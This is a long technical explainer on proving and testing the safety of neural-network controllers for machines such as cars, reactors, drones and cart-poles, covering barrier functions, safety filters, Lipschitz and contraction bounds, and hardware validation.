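A designer can prove that the state never leaves a chosen set, rather than that it follows one plan. With k = 0.7, the scalar loop is x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w(t), where the disturbance w(t) is at most 0.4 in size. The states up to X in size form an invariant set if 0.5X + 0.4 ≤ X, or X ≥ 0.8. A machine with limits at −1 and 1 is therefore safe from any start within them. With limits at −0.7 and 0.7, the same loop could move the state from 0.7 to 0.75, outside the safe set.

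Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give a general version of this test. They look for a function V, positive away from the operating point, such that for every state in the set and every permitted disturbance

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) + ψ(w), with ψ(w) ≤ ν.

The set where V ≤ ρ is invariant if ν/κ ≤ ρ and the next state stays inside the box of states under analysis. For the scalar loop, V = |x|, κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.4 again give ν/κ = 0.8.

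A barrier function b describes the safe set directly. It is positive or zero at safe states and negative elsewhere, and the loop must satisfy

b(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − λ) b(x(t)), with λ between 0 and 1.

If b starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative. For example, if there is a wall at x = 1, then b(x) = 1 − x is the distance to the wall. With λ = 0.5, the state may cover at most half of that distance in each step.

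Li and colleagues turn these conditions into inequalities that a program can check for every state in a box. The program first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds on the relevant expression and splits the box into smaller ones wherever the bounds are too loose, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive. A completed proof applies to the equations the designer enters, with disturbances inside the stated limits.

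The largest invariant set can be much smaller than the safe set. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) estimates an invariant set for a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations, each of which must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The paper's controller was tested from 194,481 grid points within these limits and found a plan that respects them, with an allowance for disturbances, from only 60,626 (31 percent). Testing grid points doesn't prove that every state between them is safe.

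The computation needed to find the largest safe set on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a barrier function usually requires less computation but covers a smaller set, and is hard to construct for nonlinear plants. Contraction can help construct one. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds a safety margin from the predicted undisturbed trajectory of a stabilized plant and the contraction tube around it, and this margin serves as a barrier function.

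### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the actuator and, if the command is unsafe, substitutes the closest safe one. For the scalar plant with a wall at 1, λ = 0.5 and disturbances of up to 0.4, the barrier condition permits the commands

u ≤ 0.1 − 0.7x.

At x = 0.8, the largest permitted command is −0.46. The filter leaves a network command of −0.6 unchanged but replaces a command of 0.3 with −0.46, so even the worst disturbance moves the state no further than 0.9.

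The filter's safety depends on the accuracy of its model. If the designer had left out the disturbance, the filter would have permitted commands up to −0.06 at the same state, and the worst disturbance would then push the state to 1.3, well past the wall. A safe command must also exist at every state in the set, and whether one does depends on the actuator's limits.

At each step, a predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of future commands that leads from the next state into a small set known to be safe, so it doesn't need a large invariant set in advance. A simpler version simulates one fixed backup action, such as full braking, and accepts the network's command if the backup would still work afterwards. Both do their computation while the machine is running, so it has to finish on time.

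Prebet and colleagues tested filters on their neural car controller. The filters use a rule about stopping positions, which for a car behind another one is

x₁ + v₁²/(2B₁) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B₂).

Here x₁ and v₁ are the controlled car's position and speed, x₂ and v₂ are those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. B₁ is the lowest deceleration the controlled car might achieve under full braking, and B₂ is the highest deceleration the car ahead can achieve. If the controlled car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop. If the car ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. With L = 5 metres, the two positions must be more than 70 metres apart. If the controller keeps the car at its current speed and might not react again for a second, the required distance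 rises to 100 metres.

In 1,000 simulated runs in which the car ahead braked hard, a car controlled by the network alone crashed 99.6 percent of the time. The network's training had rarely included such braking. Adding either of two filters prevented all crashes and raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5. One filter replaced an unsafe action with full braking, and the other chose the safe action that the network rated highest.

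All runs began in states where braking could still prevent a crash. The second filter was also meant to act only while the surroundings behaved as its model predicted. The simulator deviated from the model so often that this check would have switched the filter off in most states, so Prebet and colleagues relaxed the check. Their result is therefore strong test evidence for the filters, but the proof doesn't fully cover the simulator.

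### Prove the neural controller safe in advance

The rule for the filter came from a proof in differential dynamic logic. If a verifier confirms in advance, by the method described earlier, that the network's actions satisfy the rule throughout the invariant set, the car needs no filter. The proof assumes a straight single lane, known limits on speed, acceleration and braking, and a maximum time between decisions. These limits are symbols in the proof, so the proof holds for any values, but an engineer still has to find values that are true of the actual car.

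Prebet and colleagues trained a second network with more frequent emergency braking, and it had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a hard-braking car ahead. Verification then took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 regions of states in which the network's action broke the rule. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with hard braking, so the 1,000 crash-free runs had missed many dangerous situations.

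In 181 of the regions for normal traffic and 40 of those for hard braking, the simulated car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these crashes, and they disappeared with a finer step. In almost all cases, however, the network's own action still led to a crash.

The aircraft-advice results of Teuber and colleagues also depend on their assumptions. They proved two cases safe, but only while the other aircraft flies level. A less complete analysis found counterexamples in both cases when the other aircraft climbs or descends. Each exhaustive level-flight analysis took between 0.28 and 5.45 hours for a network with 270 neurons, the largest they had verified. Typical image and language networks are far larger.

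### Tightened constraints and a neural copy

A robust model predictive controller replans at every step and keeps each plan inside tightened limits, so the real machine stays within the original limits despite disturbances. Planning can be too slow for small processors, so Alsmeier and colleagues train a network to imitate the controller and treat the network's error as an additional disturbance.

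1. They choose the largest permitted difference ε between the network's command and the controller's. For the reactor, ε is 0.05, a tenth of the command range.
2. They tighten the planner's limits. If the plant can multiply a state error by L_x in each step, and a command error of ε and outside disturbances together add up to r, the allowance after n steps is r(L_xⁿ − 1)/(L_x − 1).
3. They limit the training error to ε_D = 0.01 and the network's Lipschitz constant to 3.5. They estimate the controller's Lipschitz constant as 3.15.
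4. They train on a grid in which every state lies within (ε − ε_D)/(3.15 + 3.5), or about 0.006, of a sample. By the covering argument used earlier for model error, the network's command is then within ε of the controller's at every state, not just at the samples.

For the reactor, L_x = 1.11 and r = 0.0035 give an allowance of about 0.05 after nine steps. The planner must keep that distance from both ends of each concentration's range, which reduces the usable range by a quarter. For a drone with a longer planning horizon, Alsmeier and colleagues calculate reductions of 31 and 37 percent. The allowance grows with the horizon because the plan includes no feedback to correct errors. Alsmeier and colleagues note that a stabilizing feedback law could keep the allowance bounded if the resulting errors contract, which would require a separate proof.

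The reactor's training set contained 6,417,883 samples. In 100 simulated runs totaling 16,000 commands, the network never violated a limit. Its largest error was 0.0009, below the permitted 0.05, and it took 0.59 milliseconds per command, compared with 20.73 for the original controller. The network was not tested on a real reactor.

Alsmeier and colleagues use the word "certified" in their paper's title, but the guarantee depends on several numbers they only estimated, including the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the controller. They estimated the controller's constant from 10,000 sampled states, which may not include the state where the controller's output changes fastest. The theorem also requires each state and its nearby sample to lie in the same smooth region of the controller, which the grid alone doesn't ensure.

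### Whether the network still needs its own guarantee

A filter can protect a machine from any network, including one that would otherwise crash it almost every time, so limiting the network's sensitivity seems unnecessary. A verifier can also check a network that has no built-in guarantee. I think this objection to built-in guarantees is hard to answer for the narrow claim that a filtered machine never leaves its safe set, because the proof depends on the filter, the model and the actuator's limits, and not on any property of the network.

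 Defenders of network guarantees reply that limited sensitivity makes verification tighter and that filters intervene less often.

The reactor example supports the first part of this reply. The number of samples needed grows with the fourth power of the sum of the two Lipschitz constants, because the plant has four state variables. If the network's limit were 35 instead of 3.5, the same certificate would need about 7 billion samples instead of 6.4 million. Alsmeier and colleagues enforced the limit by adjusting the weights during training, and a built-in bound would serve the same purpose. Lowering the limit much further would not help, because a far less sensitive network could not imitate the controller accurately.

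The evidence that limiting a network's sensitivity reduces interventions is much weaker. Prebet and colleagues compared one network with and without filters but did not vary its sensitivity, and Alsmeier and colleagues used no filter. The scalar plant also shows that the claim is not true in general. A network that always issues the command 0.3 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, yet the filter above would override it at every step starting from x = 0. The feedback u = −0.7x has a Lipschitz constant of 0.7 and never triggers the filter, because −0.7x is always below 0.1 − 0.7x. Interventions are reduced here because the command pushes the state away from the wall, which a sensitivity limit doesn't ensure.

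A guarantee that the whole loop is stable without the filter ensures that the machine reaches its target, as long as the filter stays inactive. The filter alone doesn't ensure this, since even without disturbances, the filtered constant command keeps the machine safe but leaves the state at 0.2 instead of zero. Once the filter changes a command, the original stability proof no longer applies to the loop. If the network acts on innovations, its internal model must at least receive the filtered command, for the same reason that it must receive the saturated one.

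## Check what survives a change in operating conditions

All of these proofs assume stated conditions, and a machine in service eventually leaves them. Its network receives inputs that were absent from training, disturbances get stronger, a load or wear changes the plant, or a sensor drifts. Each kind of change affects the certificates differently:

| Change | Certificate for the network | Certificate for the loop |
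|---|---|---|
| New network inputs | Holds if it covers all inputs | Holds at the states it covers |
| New disturbances | Holds | Holds within the stated disturbance limits |
| Changed plant | Holds | Holds within its margin for model error |
| Changed sensing | Holds for the readings the network receives | Holds if the proof allows for the sensor error |

Performance measurements, such as a success rate or an average error, describe the system only under the test conditions, so an engineer has to repeat them after any of these changes.

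In the scalar plant with the feedback u = −0.7x, larger disturbances can make the system unsafe even though the controller keeps its Lipschitz bound of 0.7. With disturbances of up to 0.4, the most the designer assumed, the state ends up within 0.8 of zero. Disturbances of up to 0.8 double that distance to 1.6, so the state can cross a safety limit at 1 even though the loop is still stable. If the actuator can deliver at most 1, a constant disturbance of 0.8 moves the state from 0 to 1.5 in four steps, the actuator saturates, and the state then grows without limit.

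A heavier load that raises the plant's coefficient from 1.2 to 1.8 makes the state grow by 10 percent per step. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the loop still contracts, but the state settles 0.14 below its target. If the sensor reports only a quarter of the true value, the loop becomes unstable.

### Operating points absent from training

A global Lipschitz bound also holds at inputs the network has never received, but it limits only how fast the output changes with the input. Suppose a network with a bound of 0.7 has learned the right command, −0.7, at x = 1, the edge of its training data. At x = 3, the bound permits any command from −2.1 to 0.7, so the scalar plant's next state could be from 1.5 to 4.3.

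A contraction certificate for the whole loop does cover x = 3. In the earlier design with the base controller −1.2x and an added network with a bound of 0.9, any two runs converge, even if they pass through states that were not in the training data. The network's commands may be poor in those states, but they cannot make the runs diverge.

Finite gain does not guarantee that a loop will settle at the same point from every starting state when its target changes. An example is the loop x(t+1) = φ(x(t)) + r with a constant target signal r, where φ(x) is −0.5x up to x = 2, 0.5x from x = 2.5, and a straight line in between. Since φ(x) is never more than half as large as x, the loop has a gain of 2 and returns to zero whenever r is zero. With r = 2.125, it can rest at 2.25, but a run that starts at 2.24 settles near 1.42 and one that starts at 2.26 settles at 4.25. Tests with a target of zero would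 not reveal this dependence on the starting state. Contraction rules it out at every target, which is why Barbara and colleagues prefer incremental properties for controllers that must work at untrained operating points.

A contraction certificate still refers to a particular plant. If the real coefficient is a instead of 1.2, the loop with the base controller −1.2x and a network with bound γ is certain to contract only if

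|a − 1.2| + γ < 1.

Lowering the network's bound from 0.9 to 0.5 widens the range of coefficients covered from 1.1–1.3 to 0.7–1.7, so the guarantee tolerates more change from load and wear. In their cart-pole study, Barbara and colleagues chose the bound for pole masses from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms, so their guarantee does not extend to a pole of 0.5 kilograms. Within that range, their network outperformed an LQG controller designed for the nominal mass, which they take as a sign that the network had learned to adapt to the mass.

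The certificate is also no more reliable than the model it is based on. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran, 2026) compares two path-tracking methods that use a learned model of the plant. An earlier method, C3M, trains a policy directly to satisfy contraction conditions for that model. The paper's own method, CARL, uses the model only to learn a measure of distance from the path, and rewards the policy for reducing this distance in a simulator.

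On a simulated car, C3M and CARL both had a cumulative tracking error of about 1.1 when the model's training data covered the state space evenly. When the data came only from near typical paths, the error rose to 10.8 for C3M and 1.47 for CARL. CARL avoids much of the harm from a biased model, but it needs an accurate simulator.

### Small imitation errors can grow exponentially

New inputs can also come from the network's own mistakes. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recorded runs. A small error takes the machine to a state the expert never visited, where the next error may be larger.

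*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can happen even in apparently easy conditions. The learner has only recordings of the expert's runs, does not know the plant's equations and cannot try out its policy. The plant and the expert are smooth and deterministic. The plant is incrementally stable both by itself and under the expert's control, so the effect of any single push dies out exponentially.

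They construct a family of such problems in which the learner can make its error on the expert's own states, ε, as small as desired by collecting more demonstrations. Now take any learning method that produces a smooth policy without memory, with no randomness except noise that is independent of the state. For at least one problem in the family, the expected error when the policy runs for H steps is at least

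c · min(1.05ᴴ ε, 1/(M L²)).

Here L is the policy's Lipschitz bound, M limits how fast its slope can change, and c is a constant. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A built-in Lipschitz bound does not prevent this growth, because L affects only the ceiling, which rises as L gets smaller.

The core of the proof is a pair of plants that the learner cannot tell apart. With one of the permitted parameter values, they are

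plant A: x₁(t+1) = 1.5 x₁(t) + 0.75 x₂(t) + u₁(t), x₂(t+1) = −0.75 x₁(t) + u₂(t)

plant B: x₁(t+1) = −0.875 x₁(t) + 0.75 x₂(t) + u₁(t), x₂(t+1) = u₂(t).

Both plants are stable without control, and in each the expert brings the state to zero in one step. All the demonstrations near zero start with x₁ = 0. From those states, the expert issues u₁ = −0.75 x₂ and u₂ = 0 in both plants, so the records are identical.

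A linear policy that copies this behaviour has the form u₁ = −0.75 x₂ + a x₁, and the data contain no information about a. The loop multiplies x₁ by 1.5 + a in plant A and by a − 0.875 in plant B. Plant A is stable only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and plant B only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of a stabilises both. With the best compromise, x₁ grows by about 19 percent per step, and an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 41 steps. Collecting enough extra data to make the initial error ten times smaller would delay that point by only about 13 steps.

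Issuing no command would be safe in both plants. In plant A, x₁ would grow by 50 percent per step without the stabilizing effect of x₂, and copying the expert's reaction to x₂ cancels that effect.

In simulations of such a problem, a policy fitted directly to the expert's commands performed worse as training continued, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random commands outperformed all of the learned policies because the random commands' errors did not accumulate.

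Several kinds of policy escape this construction. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate them with a plant x(t+1) = ±ρ x(t) + u(t), where ρ is above 1 and the learner does not know the sign:

- A policy with memory can infer the sign from one step and then cancel the growth.
- A policy that depends on time can alternate between −ρx and ρx, which brings the state to zero within two steps.
- A policy that chooses between these two commands at random soon reaches zero in most runs, but the state becomes very large in a few.
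- A non-smooth policy can switch between them according to the size of the state.

Action chunking, in which the network issues several commands in a row without looking at new measurements, also avoided exponential error growth in the simulations. It gives the plant's own stability time to reduce errors. Avoiding this growth in one constructed example does not make these policies safe in general. The lower bound does not apply to a REN, because a REN has memory, but that is not evidence that a trained REN would avoid the problem. If the plant is unstable without control and has enough state variables, the error can double at every step with any kind of policy.

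Better data can help. If the expert stabilizes the plant and the demonstrations cover the surrounding states well enough, the error bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Adding noise to the expert's commands is one way to get that coverage.

A loop certificate also solves the problem. Suppose the effects of different starting states and added commands fade in the learned loop with rate α and overshoot β. The policy's execution error is then at most β(2 + L)/(1 − α) times its total error on the expert's states. With β = 1, α = 0.5 and L = 0.7, the factor is 5.4 for any number of steps. But proving this about the learned loop requires knowledge of the plant, which the learner in this theorem lacks.

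### Camera input

Changes in sensing are especially hard to handle with cameras, because an image contains thousands of numbers, many of which have little to do with the plant's state. If a cloud darkens each pixel of a 10,000-pixel image by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean change is √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 could then change its command by up to 10, even though the vehicle has barely moved.

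A tighter bound also suppresses useful reactions. If the edge of a lane marking shifts sideways by one pixel, perhaps 100 pixels change by 0.5 each, a Euclidean change of 5. A bound of 0.05 limits the reaction to this shift to 0.25, half the limit of 0.5 for the cloud, because the irrelevant change is twice as large as the relevant one in this norm.

A proof about the loop also has to include the camera. If a sideways movement of 0.01 metres causes the one-pixel shift, the image changes by 5 over that distance, a ratio of 500. To keep the gain from position to command below 0.5, the limit in the earlier small-gain example, the network's gain from image to command would have to stay below 0.001.

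Even that calculation assumes that the image depends only on the vehicle's position. Cai, Fan and Bak point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* that real images also depend on the weather, other objects and much else, so there is no known mathematical description of the images a given state can produce. They therefore replace the camera with a learned image generator, which takes the state and extra variables representing the surroundings. A verifier can then analyze the generator, the controller and the plant's equations as one connected system.

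The method tracks how the command depends on the state and analyzes several time steps together, which makes the reachable sets smaller. In an aircraft taxiing example, an earlier method's final reachable set was 175 percent larger. In an emergency braking example with more detailed images, the earlier method could not prove any state safe, while the new one made a safety analysis possible.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that proving a system safe with generated images does not guarantee that it is safe in the real world. If the generator never learned to produce images of snow or a dirty lens, the proof does not cover those conditions, even if the network's Lipschitz bound holds for every possible image.

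### Statistical bounds after a change

The conformal bounds described earlier require exchangeable runs, meaning that every order of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement. A new load, a worn bearing or a different controller can violate it.

Suppose the largest model error in a run is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration runs and a target of covering 95 percent of new runs, the bound on that error is about 0.95. If a heavier load then makes every error 1.5 times as large, a new run stays within the bound only 63 percent of the time. The original 99 runs contain no sign of the change, so the engineer has to detect it another way and calibrate again.

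Cho and colleagues derive a guarantee for CARL from a conformal bound Q on the largest model error in a run. Their theorem requires the errors in the calibration runs to be exchangeable with the error in a run under a contracting policy. It also requires the learned policy to track its path better than that contracting policy does. Both conditions can fail after a change in load. Exchangeability can fail even if the load stays the same, because the contracting policy may visit different states from the controller that produced the calibration data.

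The theorem's conclusion is also very weak. It limits the square root of the sum of n squared tracking errors, divided by n, as n grows. For a robot that is always 1 metre from its path, this quantity is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. It tends to zero for any bounded error, so the theorem doesn't exclude even a large permanent one. The proof contains a more useful bound that applies at every moment, but only to the contracting policy. After the initial error has faded, the tracking error under that policy is at most

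√m̄ Q / λ

with the chosen probability, where λ is the contraction rate, m̄ is an upper limit on the distance measure, and the error is in that same measure. With the paper's settings, λ = 0.5 and m̄ = 10, this is about 6.3 times Q.

The robot experiments compared tracking errors and did not test these bounds. The researchers recorded 26 paths each for a wheeled robot, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged robot. For each robot, they used 20 paths for training, five to select a policy and one to test that policy from five starting positions. CARL outperformed both competing methods on every robot, although all three methods had large errors on the drone.

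### Updating a controller in service

A built-in gain limit lets a designer retrain a network without having to prove again that the control loop is stable, but the proof applies only if the controller stays the same during operation. Switching between two controllers during operation can destabilize a loop that is stable with either one alone.

*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) studies this problem for networks that act on innovations. At each update, the new network starts with an empty memory and receives the current state as its first input, as if a disturbance had just caused that state.

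This restart alone can cause instability. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t) and the network passes each innovation on unchanged as the command. From a state of 1, the first command is 1, which raises the state to 1.5. With an exact model and no disturbances, there are no further innovations, so the state halves at every step after that. If an engineer instead replaces the network with an identical copy at every step, each copy receives the current state as its first input, so u(t) = x(t) and the state grows by 50 percent per step.

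Saccani and colleagues permit an update at state x only if

g (m + 1) |x| ≤ r,

where g is an upper bound on the stabilized plant's gain, m is the new network's gain and r is a budget for this update. The left side limits how much the current state can contribute to the plant's motion before the next update. The squares of all the budgets must have a finite sum, so even infinitely many updates add only a finite amount of motion. The networks' gains must also stay below a common limit.

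With g = 2 and r = 0.6, a new network with gain 2 can take over only when the size of the state is at most 0.1. A network with gain 0.5 can take over at sizes up to 0.2. The engineer can attempt updates on a schedule, keeping the old network whenever the state is too large, or wait until the state is small enough.

Because the budgets must shrink, persistent noise can eventually block all updates. If each budget is half the previous one, the tenth update to a network with gain 2 can happen only if the state is below about 0.0002. A designer can use constant budgets instead, but the proof then guarantees only that the state stays bounded if the disturbances are bounded.

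In 50 simulated runs with two robots that had to pass through a narrow gap, online updates reduced the average cost by 35.1 percent compared with a fixed network trained in advance. The reduction was 40.3 percent with sudden pushes that the fixed network had not been trained for. There were no hardware tests.

The update rule assumes an exact plant model, and Saccani and colleagues leave a margin for model mismatch to future work. This gap is serious because a changed plant is a common reason to retrain a controller. If the real plant's gain is 2, the condition of Furieri and colleagues allows a network gain of up to 3.3 when the mismatch is 0.1, but only 1.7 when wear has raised it to 0.2. A new network with gain 2 could then pass the update rule but fail this condition. Showing that each network satisfies the condition separately does not prove that switching between them is safe when the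 model is wrong.

Before updating the network, the engineer has to confirm that the bounds on the plant's gain and the model mismatch still hold for the machine. The engineer also has to repeat any proof that depends on the old network's outputs at particular states. For example, the 1.9-hour verification by Prebet and colleagues applies to only one set of weights. A built-in limit removes the need to repeat a proof only if the proof uses no other fact about the network.

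## Test on hardware and monitor the assumptions

Only experiments on the machine can show whether its delay, load, actuators and sensors stay within the limits that a proof assumes. Normal operation rarely brings the machine near those limits, so repeating it is a poor check. It is more informative to vary one of these conditions at a time until the control loop fails, then compare the failure point with the calculated one.

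### Tests that attack the proof

| Assumption | Test | What an early failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Delay stays within the delay margin | Hold back every command, a little longer each time | The loop already contains lag that the model leaves out |
| Model error stays within its bound | Add weight, change the friction, use a weak battery | The error bound is too small |
| The actuator delivers what the proof assumes | Request large, fast movements, and start near the edge of the certified region | The region is too large, or the internal model receives the wrong input |
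| Sensor errors stay within their limits | Add an offset, freeze a reading, block a sensor | The proof relies on readings that the sensor cannot always supply |
| The loop stays stable indefinitely | Run far longer than in training | A slow instability or drift |

For the scalar plant with u = −0.7x, the loop should tolerate one step of delay but not two. If it starts to oscillate when the engineer adds a single step, it probably already contained about one step of delay that the model omits.

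Frequency-response tests can locate a problem more precisely. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) compares a neural controller with the proprietary controller it imitates, on the real machine. Both showed little lag below 1 hertz, but their responses differed at higher frequencies, and the neural controller was slightly less robust. The researchers also tested the neural controller with disturbances and with targets outside its training range. This controller has no formal stability guarantee, but the same tests would suit one that does.

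Test runs should also last well beyond the training horizon, since the slow instabilities that Barbara and colleagues found appeared only in longer simulations. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) reports a late failure on a physical cart that balances a pendulum. Xu and Tran trained two networks of the same size, one on a detailed model and one on a linear model that leaves out friction and some rotational inertia. Training ended when a network could balance the pendulum for about 20 seconds. In simulation, the network trained on the linear model also balanced the pendulum in the detailed model, although the cart strayed slightly past its 0.2-metre limit.

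On the real cart, that network failed in three of five runs. Two failures came within about five seconds. In the third, the pendulum looked well balanced for 15 seconds, but the cart then drifted and left the track after almost 30. The other two runs lasted more than 40 seconds, with constant shaking. The network from the detailed model stabilized the pendulum and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. A sensitivity analysis identified the missing friction on the cart as a likely cause of the failures.

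### A verified racing car with faulty LiDAR

*Case Study*, an early paper by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), compared formal verification with physical tests on a model racing car. The team trained networks to steer the car around a right-angled hallway corner using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They then used a verification program to analyze the network, the car and the sensor together, aiming to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds.

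The proof assumed that every beam returns the correct distance. The program could handle only about 40 beams, although a full scan has 1,081. Most of the networks used 21 beams, and the program verified seven of those twelve networks.

Each of the twelve then drove ten times in a hallway with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway. These are the results for the six smaller networks, which came from two training algorithms, DDPG and TD3:

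| Network | Verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 1 | yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG 2 | yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG 3 | no | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TD3, three networks | yes | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

Ivanov and colleagues tested twelve networks on a real car. In the hallway with covered surfaces, the verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs and the others in 45 of 50, which is practically the same rate. Proved safety therefore carried over to the real car in most runs, but a missing proof did not predict crashes. These data support a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered. The physical test was also easier to pass than the proved property, because the car only had to avoid hitting a wall for a run to count as safe.

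In the unmodified hallway, shiny surfaces deflected some beams, so the sensor reported no obstacle in those directions. If five beams return the maximum reading of 5 metres instead of the correct 1 metre, the combined input error is 4√5, or about 8.9 metres. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 degree per metre could change its steering by up to about 8.9 degrees, more than half of its 15-degree limit on each side. A bound on the network's sensitivity gives little protection against errors of this size.

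Once Ivanov and colleagues knew what the fault was, they reproduced it in simulation by removing five beams near the corner. In that simulation, DDPG 1 was safe in 24 percent of runs and one of the TD3 networks was safe in 75 percent. None of the algorithms they used could train a network that was robust to the fault.

### When the base controller is the weak point

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that raises doubts about designs that add a network to a base controller. The trained networks were small enough for a microcontroller, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each. A standard policy computed the whole command, while a residual policy added the network's output to that of a linear controller designed from an approximate model.

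A policy was accepted only if a statistical test in simulation showed, with 99 percent confidence, that at most 1 percent of random scenarios end in a safety violation or poor performance. For a quadrotor, all ten residual policies passed, compared with seven of the ten standard ones.

The real quadrotor gave the opposite result. The best standard policy flew through a series of waypoints in an indoor cage, while the best residual policy crashed at both 50 and 100 commands per second. On a physical cart-pole, the residual policy oscillated, and the oscillation was more persistent at the higher rate.

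Cao and colleagues blame model mismatch, which they say severely degraded the model-based controller. As evidence, they report that the residual policy outperformed the standard one in the drone manufacturer's detailed simulator, where the mismatch was small. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, and they do not report how many times they repeated the flights.

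In a companion study, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026), a linear controller of the same design as the base controller flew the same type of drone without a network. It completed a similar course slowly in still air and failed only when a powerful fan was blowing. The combination of network and base controller may therefore have been worse than the base controller alone.

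The scalar plant shows how this can happen. Suppose the base controller is −0.7x and the network has learned to add −0.4x. In a simulator without delay, the network helps a lot, shrinking the state to a tenth of its previous value at each step instead of half. If commands reach the real plant one step late, the base controller alone is still stable, but adding the network makes the state oscillate and grow by about 5 percent per step. A small-gain proof that leaves out the delay allows any network gain below 0.5, which includes this network. Including the delay lowers the limit to about 0.21.

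Designs with a built-in gain limit assume that the base controller stabilizes the real plant and that the designer knows the resulting gain. The crashes cast doubt on these assumptions, but they are not a counterexample to the designs, because the policies that crashed had no such limit.

An engineer can test this assumption in stages. The first flights use the base controller alone, with added delay and weight. Later flights multiply the network's output by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1. A failure at 0 means the base controller does not stabilize the machine under those conditions. If the proof permits the full output, a failure at 0.6 means the real loop violates one of the proof's assumptions, for example because its gain is higher than the designer calculated.

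### Statistically verified operating regions

Curcio and colleagues use the same kind of statistical test to find out how far from its target a policy can safely start.

1. They begin with an ellipsoid of starting states in which a linear controller is provably stable for a linear model.
2. They train a network on scenarios from this region and then test it in simulation on new random ones.
3. If a test scenario fails, they add it to the training set and train again.
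4. If the network passes, they enlarge the ellipsoid along one axis and repeat the process until no axis can grow further.

The final region was 6.14 times as large as the original for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. If both are ratios of volume, the two regions grew by the same average amount along each axis, about 57 percent, because the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve.

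A test of fixed size needs 459 scenarios without a failure to support a failure rate of at most 1 percent with 99 percent confidence. That confidence applies to one attempt. If the search tests 20 policies that each fail slightly more than 1 percent of the time, and the procedure does not correct for repeated attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 18 percent. The scenarios also come from a simulator, so the result does not directly measure the failure rate of the real machine.

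On a physical cart-pole, the version trained with sensor and actuator noise settled within 58 to 86 steps from three starting distances, with and without a fan. The certified linear controller usually needed more than 900 steps. On the quadrotor, both learned policies completed the course with the fan on, but the linear controller could not.

Curcio and colleagues propose using the size of the verified region to measure readiness for deployment. As evidence, they show that policies from the first training stage, verified only for the original region, did worse than the final ones, and one of them failed to stabilize the physical cart-pole. But in the study by Cao and colleagues, a residual quadrotor policy crashed even though the residual policies had larger verified regions on average than the standard ones. A large verified region in simulation is therefore weak evidence of readiness if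 the simulator omits the relevant mismatch.

### Few hardware tests of Youla-type controllers

Physical tests of RENs and other nonlinear Youla-type controllers are rare. Galimberti et al. wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, nobody had used nonlinear Youla parameterizations extensively in real systems. In the studies described earlier, Barbara et al., Kirsch et al. and Saccani et al. tested their controllers only in simulation.

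*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) is an exception. Pries and Ryll used a REN as the Youla parameter on a racing quadrotor, where it adds to the acceleration that a conventional controller commands. On a real racing course with strong wind, the drone stayed closer to its path than with the conventional controller alone or with a predictive controller. The experiment covers one course, and the paper does not report how many times the flights were repeated.

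The changes to the plant were all simulated, with 30 flight paths per condition:

| Change | Crashes, conventional | Crashes, predictive | Crashes, with REN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% more mass | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 30% less mass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% more drag | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sideways force of 15 newtons | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The last condition is severe, since 15 newtons is about twice the drone's weight. The REN also gave the smallest tracking error in all four conditions. But Pries and Ryll prove stability only for an exact model, and they acknowledge that model error could destabilize the drone unless the network has a suitable Lipschitz bound. Their hardware test is encouraging evidence of performance in wind, but it does not measure how much model error the real loop tolerates.

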